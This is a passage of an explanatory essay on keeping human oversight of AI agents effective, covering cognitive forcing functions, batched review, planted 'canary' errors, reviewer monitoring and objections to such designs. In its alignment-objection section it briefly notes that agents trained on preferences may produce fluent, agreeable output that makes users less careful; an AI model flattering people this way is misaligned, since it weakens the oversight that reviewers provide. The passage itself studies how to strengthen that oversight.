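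In Yan's study, trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they judged first. But in the farm study, analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them. They had not formally recorded their view in advance, and doing so might have made them more reluctant to switch. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will keep a stated view after the AI replies.

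The record of first answers is useful even if people later change their minds. In the earlier example, the AI gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no items wrong, and the overseer, judging alone, gets 30 wrong, with errors independent of the AI's. The overseer's first answer is right on seven of the AI's ten errors. If they abandon 60% of their answers when the AI disagrees, they will keep only about three of those seven. But the record still shows all 34 disagreements, including those seven. A second person could review only those 34 items, whatever the overseer finally decided.

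This would still miss the three errors that the overseer and the AI shared. It would also take more work than it first appears, because the overseer has to judge all 100 items before the AI can help with any of them. An employer could limit the procedure to important decisions and a random sample of the rest.

### Making people stop and think

Recording a view first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people to make them think before accepting an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed data from 199 people, who picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click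 a button to see the suggestion.

| Ingredient correctly identified | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | With a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other two rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing people to think raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting half a minute.

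Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also accepted slightly fewer correct suggestions. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, people would be right on about 63% of meals with a forcing function and 66% without one. This difference depends on the drop in accepted correct suggestions, which could be due to chance, but it shows why an employer might use a forcing function only for the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

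Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such functions may have made automation bias worse.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI plans, which are closer to an agent's work. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those asked about changed steps, but not significantly less often than those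 asked nothing.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reverses the ranking, with the assumptions group below the group that was asked nothing. It also reverses which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have accidentally coded right answers as wrong. If so, the adjusted result would favour asking about assumptions. As published, the experiment can't settle whether the questions help.

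Requiring written reasons has produced a clearer benefit. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short proposal they had written. Four had deliberate flaws, such as invented references or recommendations to use irrelevant data. In the main comparison of 129 randomly assigned students, those who had to justify each decision adopted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who decided without giving reasons. For the sound suggestions, the figures were 86% and 81%.

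These students were therefore better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious. But their written reasons were often superficial, and they still accepted about two in five flawed suggestions. The farm analysts also wrote reasons, but they did so after deciding, and the agent had already supplied good arguments. A student who had to explain why an irrelevant data source would improve the proposal had a chance to notice that it would not help.

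### Reviewing work in batches

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the reviewer all the changes at once. This reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer see how the changes fit together. The suggestion is consistent with the behaviour of Claude Code users, who reject whole plans much more often than single commands.

A batch can also make careless approval easier. Tao and colleagues point out that accepting everything takes one click, while accepting only some suggestions requires a judgement and an action for each. They tried to test an "accept all" option on a third group of students, but a configuration error prevented those who chose "accept some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the experiment provides little evidence about batches.

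An interface could combine the two approaches by batching routine edits and asking separately about any irreversible action. In the earlier example of moving a shop's records, the programmer would review the dozen edited files together, then confirm the name of the database before the agent deleted it.

### Planting errors on purpose

An employer can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors in an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them might need a break, a different task or retraining. Planted errors also help correct the mistake made by the programmer who counted only the errors they had noticed. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and also find 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 20 of them.

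How much to trust the 60% depends on how many errors the employer planted. If *c* is the measured catch rate and *n* the number of planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Margin of error | Real errors implied by finding 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | about 21 points either way | 37 to 77 |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | about 10 points either way | 43 to 60 |

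Twenty planted errors are too few to detect most changes in a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20 in January and 8 of 20 in June, the fall from 60% to 40% could easily be due to chance. With 100 errors in each month, the same fall would be convincing. But if the employer planted one error in every 50 items, a reviewer who checked 50 items a day would take 100 working days to see 100 errors. Ten reviewers would together see 100 in ten days, which would be enough to measure the team's catch rate but not any one person's.

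The choice of planted errors matters as much as their number, because participants in the hidden-defects experiment resolved some defects far more often than others. The planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes the AI has made, including subtle ones that later audits found.

Airport security has long used this method, under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that the threat was not real. If the screener misses it, a message points it out. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so this gives them practice and feedback that the job would not otherwise provide.

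Planting threats also changes the job being measured. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the planted threats may keep screeners more alert. This is useful, but the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. Airports also need a large and changing stock of images, because screeners may otherwise learn to recognise the pictures instead of the threats. The same could happen to code reviewers who kept seeing the same ignored refund.

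Planting errors in AI output is harder than planting threats in luggage. A gun is a threat in any passenger's bag, but whether a line of code is wrong depends on what the program should do. Someone also has to make sure that a planted error never reaches a customer.

### When measurement becomes surveillance

Planted errors are one way of monitoring reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people review faster without approving less, disagree with the agent less often as the work becomes more complex, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These are warning signs and don't measure what share of errors reviewers catch. A reviewer may speed up because they are tired or because they have learned where to look.

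The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. It also warns of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If a reviewer's pay depended on catching planted errors, they could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. A reviewer judged on time spent reviewing could leave the screen open while doing something else.

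An employer can discourage the first trick by also counting objections to correct work. It could reduce the other risks by telling reviewers that it plants errors, reporting results for teams rather than individuals, and keeping the results out of pay decisions. Individual feedback is still valuable because people learn from finding out what they missed, but the reviewer's manager may not need to see it.

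### Practice, rotation and separate reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people preserve their skill by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. It is unclear whether this is enough, because the Polish and Japanese studies, in which doctors alternated between working with and without AI, had conflicting results. Practising on live cases may also worsen service for some customers or patients. Practising on old cases with known answers avoids this risk and lets the employer test skill at the same time.

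Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, before their attention fades. In the permission-prompt experiment, testers refused the dangerous command less often late in a session, which gives some reason to try rotation. But the experiment did not test it. A new reviewer also needs time to find out what an agent has been doing, just as Bainbridge's plant operators needed time before a shift. Rotation probably suits people reviewing short, separate items better than people supervising a long run.

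Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who does not benefit from approving the output. A programmer who needs a feature by Friday has a reason to accept code that seems to work, while a reviewer from another team may not. The GitHub study suggests that separation is not enough, because its participants reviewed agents' pull requests as a distinct step and their approval rate still rose. A separate reviewer may also know less about what the programmer wanted, so the programmer should write down the requirements before the agent starts.

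These organisational safeguards, such as breaks, changes of reviewer and later audits, have an advantage over forcing functions because they do not rely on tired people noticing that they are tired.

### Will people adapt?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to several objections. The first is that people will learn to use agents sensibly, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

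The experiments with feedback support part of each position. People may well adapt if they find out which errors they missed, but in ordinary work they often don't find out.

### Will better tools be enough?

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools would help, and several of their own proposals are tools. They reply that people still have to engage with whatever a tool displays, and that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule or give a reviewer expertise they lack.

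Some tools seem promising. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues) reports that explanations designed around likely misunderstandings can improve people's own decisions. Tools can also reduce how much people need to check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates what share of cases a person would have to review for an AI agent to reach 76% reliability in auditing medical records. GPT-5.4, which was right 72.8% of the time alone, needed review of 39.2% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5, which was right 72.5% of the time, needed review of only 29.6%.

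For 1,000 audits, that is a difference of 96 reviews between two agents that look equally good on a leaderboard. An agent that expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong lets people concentrate on the cases that need review. But the calculation depends on assumptions about the reviewers. If they accept the agent's errors, choosing the right cases for them will achieve little.

A more accurate AI may not improve the combined result of human and AI as much as expected. The HBS AI Institute draws this lesson from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters who received AI assistance of varying quality.

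### Will alignment make oversight unnecessary?

Another objection is that developers will eventually align agents so well with human wishes that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on progress no one has yet demonstrated, and people are already using agents. They also doubt that an agent serving users with conflicting needs could ever be free of failures. Training on users' preferences would not solve the problem by itself, because users may prefer fluent, agreeable output that makes them less careful.

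Their reply is stronger for the present than for the distant future. If agents failed very rarely and their failures did little harm, checking less would be the right response. But an employer would need good evidence of this, and could not rely on approvals from people who had stopped checking. Some independent testing would therefore have to continue even if routine oversight did not.

### Who will put up with the friction?

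The most practical objection is that users dislike these designs. In *To Trust or to Think*, people caught the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoyed demanding thinking gained the most from forcing functions, but preferred not to have them. Earlier work summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) also found a tension between reducing over-reliance and pleasing users. A company that sells AI tools has a reason to remove steps its customers dislike, and customers often turn them off when they can, as Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

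Paying people to be careful becomes more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organisations may have more trouble motivating overseers when an AI fails rarely and unpredictably. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful review at £1, and such a review catches 60% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a bonus of about £17 per error caught makes the effort worthwhile, because 0.10 × 0.6 × £17 is just over £1. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be about £167.

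Planting errors could reduce the bonus needed. If the employer added errors to another 5% of items and reviewers could not tell them from real ones, a bonus of about £28 would be enough. However, the employer would pay it more often, and would have to deduct something for false alarms to discourage reviewers from objecting to everything.
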